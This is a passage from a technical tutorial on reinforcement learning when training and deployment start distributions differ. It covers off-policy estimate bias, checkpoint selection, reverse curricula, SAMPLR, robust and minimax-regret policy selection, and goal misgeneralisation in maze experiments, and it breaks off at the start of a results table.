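*The Impact of Initial Start Distribution Mismatch on Policy Evaluation* (Sabău, 2024), a bachelor's thesis, tested a DICE estimator on logs with seven different start distributions. The agent moved around a 10-by-10 grid and earned more per step the closer it was to a goal in one corner. The true value was calculated for roughly uniform starts. The estimate was about 0.87 (too low) when the logs started far from the goal, about 0.99 (too high) when they started next to it, and about 0.93 (slightly too high) for most of the other distributions.

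Sabău found no clear relationship between the error and the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. KL divergence ignores rewards, so it can't show whether an estimate will be too high or too low. The estimates are, however, close to what the policy would earn from each log's own starts. An agent that starts 16 moves from the goal and walks straight there averages about 0.88 per step over 100 steps, and one that starts next to the goal averages almost 1. This pattern is what one would expect if the log's starts had been used in the second term, but five datasets for each start distribution and a single environment are too few to establish the cause.

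### Picking the best of many checkpoints

Training usually produces many saved versions of the policy, called **checkpoints**. The highest test score among them tends to be too high, even without any shift, because it is often partly due to luck. Suppose 20 checkpoints all succeed 70 per cent of the time and each is tested on 1,000 independent episodes. The best observed score will be about 72.7 per cent on average. If the engineers reweight the scores and the effective sample size falls to 190, the best score will average about 76 per cent. Reweighting removes the bias from the wrong starts but increases the bias from choosing the highest score. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh episodes gives an unbiased score.

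In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for language models, reporting each method's best checkpoint instead of the one at a fixed training budget raised scores by an average of 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. Some of that increase may be real improvement from stopping training at a better time. The largest leads held under both selection rules, but several leads of less than a point did not.

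The same check is possible with logged data. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) chose among policies using data from the Drink Less health trial, and reported the effective sample size and largest weight for each candidate. The chosen policy's effective sample size was 58.9 per cent of the sample, and no candidate had a weight above 2.375. The procedure chose the same policy in all 50 splits of the data into selection and estimation sets.

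Shift adds a different error, because the checkpoint that is best under μ may not be best under ρ. For image classifiers and similar models, *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) points out that no rule that uses only the original data can always pick the best checkpoint if the target distribution can be anything. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compared the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy on the original data with the one that was most accurate on the new data. In two settings, choosing by validation accuracy achieved only about 53 and 26 per cent of the available gain. The remainder somewhat overstates what a realistic method could recover, because the checkpoint that scores highest on the new data does so partly by luck.

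One remedy is to weight the validation results before choosing. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a 2007 version for supervised learning that multiplies each validation error by the ratio of the target density to the original density. For an agent, the equivalent is to choose the checkpoint with the highest Σ_g ρ_g v̂_g.

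### When a ranking survives the shift

Choosing a policy requires only the right order, so inaccurate scores can still lead to the right choice. Let D(π) = J_ρ(π) − J_μ(π) be the change in a policy's score. Then

J_ρ(A) − J_ρ(B) = [J_μ(A) − J_μ(B)] + [D(A) − D(B)].

If every policy loses the same number of points in deployment, the ranking stays the same, however large the loss. If the changes in score differ by at most δ between any two policies, a policy that leads another by more than δ under μ still leads under ρ. The policy with the highest estimated test score then scores below the best policy under ρ by at most δ plus twice the largest error in the estimated test scores. For the delivery robot, P loses 3.5 points more than Q, which exceeds P's test lead of 1.3, so the ranking reverses.

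Choosing between policies requires only a ranking, and *RACE* (2026) relies on this. It scores robot checkpoints by comparing their predictions with successful recorded runs, without moving the robot, and aims for a ranking that correlates with success rates under a given initial-state distribution. If the recordings don't represent the deployment starts, a ranking that is good for the recorded starts may not hold in deployment.

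Testing policies from the same starting states makes them easier to rank. If two policies' returns have a correlation of 0.8 across starts, paired tests need only a fifth as many episodes as independent tests to estimate the difference with the same precision. *Mulligan* (2026) scores all of its real-robot policies on the same 50 starting states, none of which it used to collect data. It also alternates between policies within a session, because in an earlier study a policy went from 13 successes in 20 trials to none in 8, from identical starts, after an unrelated change in the laboratory. Without alternation, such a change could be mistaken for a difference between policies.

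### Reporting where the chosen policy wins

A single score hides how much the choice depends on ρ. The following procedure makes this visible:

1. State ρ as a share for each group of starting states, with its source and margin of error.
2. Test all candidates from the same starts, with a fixed number in each group.
3. Choose a policy using the weighted scores, then test it and its closest rivals again on fresh episodes.
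4. Report the results by group, the crossover weights and the range of ρ over which the chosen policy still wins.

With two groups, suppose that A leads by g points in one and B leads by h in the other. The policies tie when A's group has a weight of h/(g + h), which gives the 5/7 found earlier for P and Q. With more groups, one can vary one share at a time and keep the others in proportion. In this example, two new delivery policies start from three kinds of places:

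| Start | Expected share | Policy A | Policy B | A wins if the share is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 40% | 10 | 9 | above 25% |
| Side street | 40% | 6 | 7.5 | below 47% |
| Car park | 20% | 8 | 6 | above 11% |

A scores 8.0 and B scores 7.8. The last column suggests some room for error, but the shares can also change together. Moving 6 per cent of all runs from the car park to the side street is enough to make B better, because each percentage point moved reduces A's lead by 0.035.

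Sampling error narrows the range further. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 3 points and each group has 200 starts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for A's lead at the expected ρ runs from −0.05 to 0.45, so the tests haven't established which policy is better even there. With 800 starts per group, the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.32, and the tests support A up to a side-street share of about 43 per cent, compared with 47 per cent when sampling error is ignored.

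The estimate of ρ has its own error. If the 40 per cent share for the side street comes from 200 recorded deployment starts, its 95 per cent interval is about 33 to 47 per cent, which reaches the crossover. Recording more deployment starts may then help as much as running more tests. If the shares remain uncertain, the engineers can instead compare the policies by their worst scores over the plausible range of ρ.

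## Training on purpose from other starting states

Engineers who know the deployment start distribution ρ often train the agent from a different distribution μ, even though the goal is still a high J_ρ. An agent that starts from ρ may almost never reach a reward, which leaves it with little to learn from. It may also rarely reach the states that decide whether a run succeeds, such as a narrow passage between two hazards. The theory of restart distributions supports choosing μ separately, because its guarantee depends on how well μ covers the states that the best policy visits.

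### Starting next to the goal

In the row of 50 states described earlier, an agent that acts at random almost never reaches the goal. If it starts one state away, its first move reaches the goal one time in three. Once it has learned that move, it can start two states away, where it again needs only one lucky move. Moving the start back one state at a time teaches the agent the whole row in about 50 short stages.

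In 2017, Florensa, Held and colleagues, in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Robotic Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning*, automated this idea for robot arms. They observed that many tasks are easier to undo than to do. A robot that can't yet put a ring on a peg can easily pull one off. Their **reverse curriculum** works as follows:

1. Put the robot in a state where the task is complete, such as the ring on the peg.
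2. Take random actions from there, 50 steps at a time, and collect the states along the way.
3. Train the policy briefly from 200 of these states, plus 100 starting states from earlier rounds.
4. Keep the states from which the policy succeeded between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, and repeat step 2 from those.

The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of a starting state is the probability of reaching the goal from it. If every run from a state fails, or every run succeeds, the results don't distinguish better actions from worse ones. The older starting states in step 3 keep the policy from forgetting what it has learned. New starting states come from having the robot take actions, because a random change to its joint angles could put the arm inside another object.

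The researchers scored each policy from starts spread over the arm positions that put the ring or key within 40 cm of its target. Policies trained directly from those starts succeeded about 10 per cent of the time with the ring and 2 per cent with the key, mostly when the task was nearly complete at the start. The reverse curriculum did considerably better on both. Without the selection in step 4, it still beat direct training but learned more slowly. In a maze, direct training sometimes produced a policy that could approach the goal from only one side, because the few early successes had all come from that side and the updates pushed the agent in the same direction everywhere.

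The method needs a simulator that can start in any state, one known goal state, and a task in which random actions can lead from the goal to every start and back. The last condition rules out irreversible tasks such as cracking an egg. The curriculum spreads from the goal in every direction, so if all deployment starts lie in one region far from the goal, much of the training happens elsewhere.

### Starts from demonstrations and from visited states

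A recording of an expert doing the task provides states along a successful route, some close to the goal and some far away. Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022), in *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, tested such starts in the tabletop task where a gripper moves a mug. They trained one agent from the usual starts and another from states that the optimal policy visits, then scored both from the usual starts. The second agent learned faster, and its final performance was nearly 18 per cent better.

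A robot outside a simulator can't jump to a recorded state, so one method trains a second policy to take it there. A classifier learns to tell demonstration states from the states this second policy reaches, and the policy earns more reward the more its states look like demonstrations. The robot alternates between the two policies, attempting the task from wherever the second one leaves it. On the hardest of three simulated tasks with rare rewards, this raised the success rate by more than 40 per cent, while all the other methods in the comparison failed completely.

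Without a demonstration, one can choose starting states based on those the current policy visits. Aittahar, Fonteneau and Ernst (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms where Starting States are Sampled*, fitted a probability distribution to these states during training and drew new starts from it. They scored the policies from the original starts in three small control tasks, with 30 runs of each method. The method clearly improved scores in a task with a mass on a spring, but its final scores in a catching game and a ship-steering task were close to those from ordinary training. In the ship task, uniform starts led to far worse scores than either of these methods, so a broad μ can also harm training. The method was sensitive to its settings, and it can't lead an agent to a reward that its policy never comes near.

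### Weighting starts by how soon runs end

Demonstration states are not all equally useful to practise from. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, from July 2025, gives more weight to those from which the agent's runs end early, on the assumption that these states are dangerous. Every demonstration state begins with a weight of 1. After a run of L steps, with a maximum of H, the weight of its starting state becomes

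max[(H − L)/H, δ],

where δ is a small positive number that keeps every state in use. With a maximum of 500 steps, a crash after 50 steps gives a weight of 0.9, and a run of 450 steps gives 0.1. The method also adjusts the weights of nearby states. Run length is only a rough measure of danger: if reaching the goal also ends a run, starts close to the goal get high weights too.

The test environment has two large areas joined by a narrow bridge between pits of lava. The agent gets no reward or penalty until it reaches the goal or falls in. Several methods trained for 300,000 steps, with 25 runs each, and the researchers scored them from the original starts and from a broader set:

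- Soft actor-critic, a standard method without demonstrations, failed to reach the goal.
- Implicit Q-learning, which learned only from recorded data, did well from the original starts but much worse from the broader ones.
- Two methods that combined demonstrations with practice learned more slowly than the new method and were less robust to the broader starts.
- The new method did well from both sets of starts. It matched or exceeded the two combined methods even when they had 15 times as much expert data.

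The paper also reports results for other weightings of the same demonstration states. Learning was far slower with equal weights, and also with weights that favoured states near the goal early in training, much like a reverse curriculum. Fixed weights based on how dangerous each state was for a random policy gave the fastest early progress, but performance from the broader starts later fell because the weights didn't change as the agent improved. These comparisons cover a single maze in which danger is concentrated at one crossing, which suits a method designed to find danger.

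### Exploring before the run begins

*Explore-Go* varies the starting states without demonstrations or special resets. At the beginning of each training episode, the agent explores for a random number of steps, ignoring the task's rewards. The state it reaches becomes the starting state, and the agent learns the task only from what happens afterwards. In use, it skips the exploration.

Training from other starting states should help with new starts that the agent could reach during training. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explain why it can also help in levels that the agent could never reach. In their example, an agent must get to the centre of a cross. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starts the agent at the end of a different arm. An agent that always takes the best route sees each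 colour with only one correct action, so it can learn to respond to the colour instead of its position. If it explores first, it sees every position with every colour, so colour alone no longer predicts the correct action. An ordinary PPO agent solved all four training levels but not levels with new colours, where the agent that explored first did much better.

The method also improved performance in new layouts of the four-room grid and in a first-person maze. Exploring more did not work as well by itself. In the four-room grid, a DQN agent that explored throughout training covered more states and actions than one that explored only at the start of runs, but its value estimates were less accurate and it generalised worse. An exploring agent often takes actions that its policy would not, so it sees less of the reward its policy would earn. The agent that explores only at the start then follows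 its policy from the state it has reached, so it can learn that state's value properly.

The exploration steps use training time without directly teaching the task, and they may not reach useful states. In the original tests on the 16 Procgen games, *Explore-Go* seemed to help in three, did slightly worse in two and made no clear difference in the other 11.

### Training on easier levels

When the state includes the level (one complete version of an environment), designers can also change μ by choosing easier levels. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing training terrain for five simulated four-legged robots. The table shows success rates in per cent for three of these methods on three of the robots. "Full range" means random terrain at full difficulty, "easy" means the same kind of terrain at a tenth of the difficulty,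 and "adaptive" raises the difficulty of a terrain after at least half of the runs on it succeed.

| Robot | Test terrain | Full range | Easy | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go1 | Random, quarter difficulty | 34.9 | 61.6 | 62.3 |
| Go1 | New types | 30.2 | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Barkour | Random, quarter difficulty | 20.9 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Barkour | New types | 22.3 | 28.3 | 42.8 |
| Spot | Random, quarter difficulty | 14.9 | 14.1 | 16.5 |
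| Spot | New types | 9.9 | 8.0 | 11.9 |

For Go1 and Barkour, training on easy terrain alone accounts for almost all of the adaptive method's advantage at quarter difficulty. Part of that advantage may come from a closer match between training and test terrain, since a quarter is nearer to a tenth than to full difficulty. But matching μ to the test distribution didn't produce the best policy for any of the five robots. Training on the full range was significantly worse than the best method even on fresh terrain from that range. On the new types of terrain, adapting the difficulty helped Go1 and Barkour much more than easy terrain alone did.

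Training can also run into problems when μ keeps changing. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from automatically generated physics puzzles. The network's weights grew the most in the most complex puzzles, where its value predictions also became worse at ranking outcomes. Limiting the size of the weights raised returns, especially in the most complex puzzles, even though the curriculum's rules stayed the same. The study doesn't establish that the changing curriculum caused the decline in the predictions, and agents trained with the adaptive curriculum still earned higher returns than those trained on random levels from a fixed distribution.

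### When a curriculum teaches the wrong policy

A good training distribution can also make the wrong policy optimal. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call the change in how often each kind of environment occurs **curriculum-induced covariate shift**. Their example is a self-driving car on roads that are rarely icy. A curriculum may include a lot of ice because it is hard to drive on. If the car can't see the ice, it may learn to drive slowly on every road.

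Suppose driving fast earns 10 points on a dry road and −30 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 6 on both. If the road is icy with probability p, driving fast earns 10 − 40p on average, so it is better when p is below 0.1. In training, half of the roads are icy, so driving fast earns −10 on average and the car learns to drive slowly. In use, only 2 per cent of roads are icy, so driving fast would earn 9.2 on average, and the car loses 3.2 points per trip by driving slowly.

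To find out when this kind of bias matters, let θ be the hidden parameter (here, whether the road is icy) and τ the agent's history of observations and actions so far. The value of continuing with policy π in use is

V_use(π | τ) = Σ_θ p_use(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ),

where, by Bayes' rule, p_use(θ | τ) is proportional to p_use(θ) p(τ | θ). Here p(τ | θ) is the probability of the observations in τ if the parameter is θ and the agent takes the actions in τ. Neither this probability nor V(π | τ, θ) depends on how often each θ occurs. The curriculum changes only one factor, replacing p_use(θ) with p_train(θ).

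If the history reveals the parameter to be θ*, then p(τ | θ) is zero for every other θ, and the agent should be certain of θ* under either distribution. The sum reduces to V(π | τ, θ*), so every policy has the same value in training as in use, and the same policy is best. This requires the distributions to have **shared support**, meaning that any parameter value that can occur in one can also occur in the other. If training never includes ice, p_train(θ*) is zero on an icy road, and the car may do anything there.

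If the history leaves some doubt, the frequencies do matter. Suppose the car has a sensor that detects 80 per cent of icy roads and gives a false alarm on 10 per cent of dry ones. The table shows the probability of ice and the best speed in each case.

| What the car can tell | Ice in use | Best speed in use | Ice in training | Best speed in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | Fast | 50% | Slow |
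| Sensor signals ice | 14% | Slow | 89% | Slow |
| Sensor is silent | 0.5% | Fast | 18% | Slow |
| Road is visibly dry | 0% | Fast | 0% | Fast |
| Road is visibly icy | 100% | Slow | 100% | Slow |

Biased training changes the best speed only in the first and third rows. In the second, it distorts the probability of ice but not enough to change the decision. An unknown parameter is therefore necessary for this kind of harm but doesn't guarantee it. This reasoning applies when the agent can act differently after every history. If its memory or network is too limited to do so, the frequencies can matter even when the history reveals the parameter, as with other kinds of state aliasing.

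The walking robots in the terrain benchmark couldn't see the ground ahead either. A robot trained only on the full range may have learned a gait too cautious for gentler terrain, which could partly explain its low scores at quarter difficulty.

### Two ways to correct the bias

The simpler fix is to draw the hidden parameters from their true distribution and let the curriculum choose everything else. Jiang and colleagues call this **naive grounding**. The curriculum could still choose difficult bends, but only 2 per cent of the training roads would be icy. The car would learn the right speed for ordinary roads and get little practice at controlling a skid.

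Their second repair, **SAMPLR**, keeps the extra ice but corrects what the agent learns from it. At each training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It uses the true distribution and the agent's history to calculate how likely each value of the hidden parameter is.
2. It draws a value from these probabilities and sets up a copy of the current situation with that value.
3. It applies the agent's action in the copy and trains the agent on the resulting reward and next state, called a **fictitious transition**.
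4. The original run continues with the parameter that the curriculum chose.

Suppose the sensor is silent on an icy training road. If the car drives fast, the original run ends in a crash. But in use, the road is icy only about 0.5 per cent of the time when the sensor is silent, so most of the copies are dry. Driving fast in the copies earns about 9.8 points on average, compared with 6 for driving slowly, so the car learns to drive fast when the sensor is silent. Once the car has started to skid, ice is much more likely given its history, so the copies are usually icy too. The curriculum can therefore give the car plenty of practice with skids without teaching it that most roads are icy.

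The correction works for the same reason that state weighting doesn't matter to an agent that can act differently in every state, except that histories take the place of states. The curriculum changes how often each history occurs, but the fictitious transitions give each history its true consequences, and the agent can choose the best action after each one separately. The guarantee covers only histories that occur in training, and it assumes the learning algorithm finds the best policy.

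### SAMPLR's results and requirements

Jiang and colleagues first tested a task where naive grounding is enough. An agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats an apple or a banana. Eating the apple earns 3 points in the 70 per cent of levels where it is correct, and eating the banana earns 10 in the rest. The agent can't tell which fruit is correct, so it should always choose the banana, which earns 3.0 on average compared with 2.1 for the apple. With levels drawn at random from the true distribution, training stalled at an average return of about 1.0 because the agent struggled to get through the rooms.

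An uncorrected curriculum did even worse. It chose levels by estimated regret and kept changing which fruit was usually correct, so the agent never settled on one. With naive grounding, the curriculum could vary the number of rooms but not the odds of each fruit being correct. The agent then solved levels with more rooms and learned to choose the banana. The hidden parameter affects only the final reward in this task, so SAMPLR works the same way as naive grounding.

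The second test was a racing game with invisible ice, on which the car could neither accelerate nor brake. Under the true distribution, ice covered about 6 per cent of the track on average. The researchers then tested the trained agents on longer and more complex Formula 1 tracks. The table shows average returns over 10 training runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Icy share of track | Random levels | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
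|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 (23) | 543 (21) | 618 (6) | 616 (6) |
| 20% | 332 (63) | 323 (60) | 363 (15) | 393 (13) |
| 40% | 95 (41) | 43 (38) | 75 (39) | 195 (11) |
| 60% | −76 (24) | −115 (12) | −79 (25) | −1 (17) |
| 80% | −131 (11) | −151 (6) | −139 (9) | −111 (7) |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under the true distribution and did better on tracks with much more ice. Its advantage over the other methods was statistically significant at 40 per cent ice and above. The uncorrected curriculum had the lowest average in every row because it gave the agent too little ice, the opposite of the problem in the self-driving example. Returns were higher on dry tracks and the regret estimates grew with them, so the curriculum favoured dry tracks. A curriculum meant to find difficult cases therefore may not include more of them.

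SAMPLR has two requirements. The first is a simulator that can return to a specific state, so that the algorithm can set up the copies. In the racing test, a second simulator copied the car's exact position and motion, and the algorithm redrew the ice on the track ahead using an exact count of the icy sections already crossed. If four of the first ten sections were icy, for instance, it would redraw the rest with an average ice rate of 19 per cent, even if the curriculum had chosen a track with 60 per cent ice. A learned model could replace the second simulator, but its errors would affect the training, a problem the experiment avoided.

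The second requirement is to know the true distribution of the hidden parameters. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples when nobody knows it in advance. SAMPLR then corrects the training towards that estimate, whether or not it is accurate. If engineers in the earlier example assume that 2 per cent of roads are icy when the true figure is 15 per cent, the car will still learn to drive fast when it has no other information, and will earn 4 points per trip instead of the 6 it would earn by driving slowly.

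## Choosing a policy when deployment states are unknown

A correction like SAMPLR's depends on an estimate of the true distribution, and sometimes engineers have none they trust. A company about to sell its first delivery robots has no data on where customers will switch them on, but it still has to choose a policy. If one policy is best from every starting state, as R was, the company can use it. Otherwise it needs a rule for choosing without a reliable ρ, and different rules can lead to different policies.

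### Four rules, four choices

Suppose the company has four new policies. In its tests, 70 per cent of runs started at the depot, 20 per cent in the side street and 10 per cent in a car park. The table shows each policy's value from each place and its score under four rules.

| Policy | Depot | Side street | Car park | Average | Worst value | Largest regret | Worst nearby average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
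| W | 10 | 2 | 0 | **7.4** | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| X | 9 | 4 | 1 | 7.2 | 1 | 4 | **5.6** |
| Y | 7 | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 1 | **3** | 5.2 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | **3** | 6 | 3.7 |

- The company could guess that ρ will equal the test distribution μ and pick the best average, which is W's.
- It could pick the policy with the highest **worst-case value**, min_s v_π(s). Z earns at least 3 points from everywhere.
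- Under **minimax regret**, it picks the policy with the smallest value of max_s [v\*(s) − v_π(s)]. Here v\*(s) is the best achievable value in each place, assumed to be 10, 8 and 3. Y is never more than 3 points below it.
- Under **distributionally robust** selection, it picks the policy with the highest min_d J_d(π), where d ranges over distributions close to μ. Suppose "close" means that up to 20 per cent of runs may start somewhere else than in the tests. The worst such change for W moves these runs from the depot to the car park, which costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. X has a slightly lower average but loses only 1.6 points, so it comes out ahead.

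If the guess about ρ is right, X averages 0.2 points per run less than W, Y 0.8 less and Z 3.5 less. That is a large loss to accept for Z's guarantee, because Z does better than Y only if more than 60 per cent of runs start in the car park. If the runs were spread evenly over the three places, Y would average 5.3, X 4.7, W 4.0 and Z 3.7.

Choosing randomly between Y and W before each run can improve on always following Y. If the robot follows Y in three quarters of runs and W in the rest, its largest expected regret falls from 3 to 2.25, and its average under μ rises to 6.8.

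Distributionally robust selection also requires guessing how far ρ may be from μ. If less than 10 per cent of runs can move, it selects W, as the plain average does. Between 10 and 40 per cent it selects X, between 40 and 50 per cent Y, and above 50 per cent Z, as the worst-case rule does. With KL divergence as the measure of distance, any distribution that includes a starting place absent from μ is infinitely far from μ, so the rule gives no protection against new starting places.

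Most research on this rule concerns uncertain transitions. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, defines a policy's robust value as its worst value over a set of possible transition probabilities. Choosing the size of that set is also difficult. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises methods that fix the size in advance, because this can make training unstable or the policy too cautious. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shrinks the set for a state as the agent visits it more often. A company could similarly allow smaller departures from its estimate of ρ as it records more deployment starts.

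### One hopeless starting place

Now suppose customers sometimes switch the robot on in a locked yard. No policy can deliver from there, and the engineers stop each run at −20 points. All four policies then have a worst-case value of −20, so they tie under the worst-case rule. Every policy has zero regret in the yard because none could have done better, so minimax regret still selects Y.

The yard also affects distributionally robust selection. If up to 20 per cent of runs may move there, X loses its lead and ties with W at 1.4 points. The worst change now moves runs to the yard, where all the policies do equally badly, so differences between the policies elsewhere have less effect on the result.

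The worst-case rule can leave policies tied, and it can also select a poor one. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two environments. One policy earns 0 in both, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The worst-case rule selects the first policy because its lowest score is 0 rather than −1. That policy's largest regret is 100, compared with 1 for the other policy.

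The same problem arises in training if a program searches for the levels where the agent earns least. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried this with a simulated mouse that had to find cheese in a maze. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 per cent of ordinary training mazes, but in most experiments such mazes made up around 80 per cent of those the program stored for training. The agents learned so little that they did badly even in ordinary mazes.

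### What regret costs on average

Minimax regret can also lower the average score. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy always succeeds and scores 75 in each of five environments. Five other policies average 80 over the environments, but each can fail. For instance, each might score 0 in a different environment and 100 in the other four. The reliable policy's largest regret is then 25 and the others' is 100, so minimax regret selects the reliable policy. Whatever the true weights of the environments are, at least one of the other policies averages 80 or more, which is at least 5 points higher than the reliable policy's average.

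Dennis and colleagues prove that minimax regret protects against failure when the returns for success and failure are clearly separated. Suppose the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. That policy's regret is always smaller than the gap. Any policy that fails in a solvable environment has a regret at least as large as the gap, so minimax regret rules it out. Someone who cares more about completing deliveries than about average speed may accept a lower average speed in exchange for this protection.

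Agents in practice may not face such a trade-off, because they are often far from the best possible policy. In their Overcooked study, Wang and Liu also tried to maximise an agent's score from the worst altered kitchen. They first taught the agent to act sensibly in altered kitchens, then trained it further on a mixture of those and the standard one. In the Cross layout, this raised the average score with disruptive items from 5.0 to 196.3, and the score in the standard kitchen from 399.5 to 459.7. In all six layouts, both types of agent they tested scored higher in the standard kitchen than agents given more of the ordinary training.

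Robust training did hurt performance when it targeted the wrong kind of change. An existing method for protecting agents against small observation errors scored only 287.6 in the standard Cross kitchen, and 51.1 with disruptive items. More generally, Chen and colleagues found that robust methods' lead over ordinary ones shrank from 10.3 to 5.1 points as shifts became more severe. These figures combine many kinds of shift, so they don't show how well the methods handle new starting states in particular.

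### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The choice of rule also matters for **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training, then competently pursues it in deployment, where the two goals differ. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. If the mouse learns to go to the corner, it will usually find the cheese during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse will still find its way to the corner and miss the cheese.

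Agents can also fail from a new start because they are unable to perform the task. Wang and Liu observed that the added kitchen items mostly caused this kind of failure, rather than leading agents to pursue a different goal.

There is evidence that agents can have consistent preferences in situations their training never covered. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colours in mazes. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one it reached first. For each agent, they scored every object using the agent's choices in some of the pairs. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 per cent of the remaining pairs.

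Shape generally influenced these choices more than colour did. Agents often kept preferences from a first stage of training after they trained on a different goal. An agent's behaviour in new levels may therefore depend on which features stood out early in training, even if it earns a high return in all its training levels.

### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study this problem by comparing a **true goal**, such as reaching the cheese, with a **proxy goal**, such as reaching the corner. As before, the level counts as part of the starting state. They distinguish two kinds of level:

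- In a **non-distinguishing level**, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is an example.
- In a **C-distinguishing level**, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return for the true goal. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are examples. C here is a loss, not the mismatch ratio.

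Moving the cheese doesn't always make a level distinguishing. If walls cut the cheese off from the mouse, every policy earns zero reward, so the level gives the agent no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner.

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, where β > α. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy is approximately optimal if its average return in training is within ε of the best possible.

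The first theorem covers training that maximises average return. If α is at most ε, some approximately optimal policy pursues the proxy goal throughout deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. The proof uses a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal in every level and falls more than C short of the best return in every distinguishing level. This policy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 point in the distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels.

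With α = ε = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, a policy within 0.01 of the training optimum can fall more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 short of the deployment optimum. If the same distinguishing levels become 90 times as common, the bound based on the mismatch ratio limits the loss to 90 × 0.01 = 0.9. The theorem proves that a policy with much of this loss exists, but not that a learning algorithm will find it.

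The second theorem covers minimax regret. If a policy's largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest possible, its expected return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any deployment distribution over the same set of levels. The agent observes the level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has zero regret. The smallest possible value is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has an expected regret of at most ε in every level. In the example, such a policy loses at most 0.01 instead of more than 0.72.

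Conversely, a policy that stays within ε of the best return under *every* distribution of levels must be approximately optimal for minimax regret. If the search for the worst levels only finds a level whose regret is within η of the largest, the possible loss in deployment rises to ε + η.

The two theorems use the same ε, but meeting it is much harder under minimax regret because a policy must come within 0.01 of the best return in every level, not just on average. Training for average return could give similar protection if its error were small enough. With α = 0.01, an average training loss of 0.0001 would limit the average loss in distinguishing levels to 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01. In practice, regret-based training has the advantage of giving the agent more distinguishing levels to learn from than the one in a hundred it would otherwise see.

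### When levels look alike

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't tell which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical but have the goal at opposite ends. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing the wrong end earns -1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 that training can't remove.

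Suppose the agent may also start in ordinary mazes, where it can see the way to a reward of 0.9. Even if it fails all of these, its regret there is at most 0.9, which is lower than its regret in the T-shaped mazes. A policy that fails every ordinary maze can therefore still satisfy minimax regret. A program that selects the mazes with the highest regret keeps choosing the T-shaped ones, so the agent may never learn to solve the others.

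Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to such cases by adding a term to the possible loss. The term is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, minus the lowest regret that any policy can achieve under the deployment distribution. If deployment consists entirely of ordinary mazes, the term is 1 − 0 = 1. No policy can lose more than 0.9 in those mazes, so the guarantee provides no information.

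Beukman and colleagues propose continuing training in stages. After the agent has done as well as it can in the T-shaped mazes, its behaviour there stays fixed, and the next stage minimises the largest regret in the remaining levels. Repeating this keeps the original guarantee and never increases the largest regret in the remaining levels. Their algorithm clearly outperformed ordinary regret-based training in tests where much of the regret was unavoidable. Hidden features can also make regret-based training too cautious for the true distribution, as Jiang and colleagues warn with the example of the icy roads.

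### The mouse experiments

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches in three grid worlds. To maximise average return, they used domain randomisation, which draws every training level from a fixed distribution. They compared it with two regret-based methods, PLR⊥ and ACCEL. PLR⊥, a form of prioritised level replay, trains on a store of up to 4,096 levels with high estimated regret. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones. In the main experiments, these changes could copy and vary distinguishing levels but could not turn other levels into distinguishing ones.

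Each regret-based method used one of two estimates of regret. One subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in the level. The other subtracts that average from the best possible return, which the researchers could calculate exactly in these small worlds. They varied α from 0.001 to 10 per cent and tested the agents on levels that were mostly distinguishing.

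| Environment | Proxy goal | Domain randomisation | Regret-based training |
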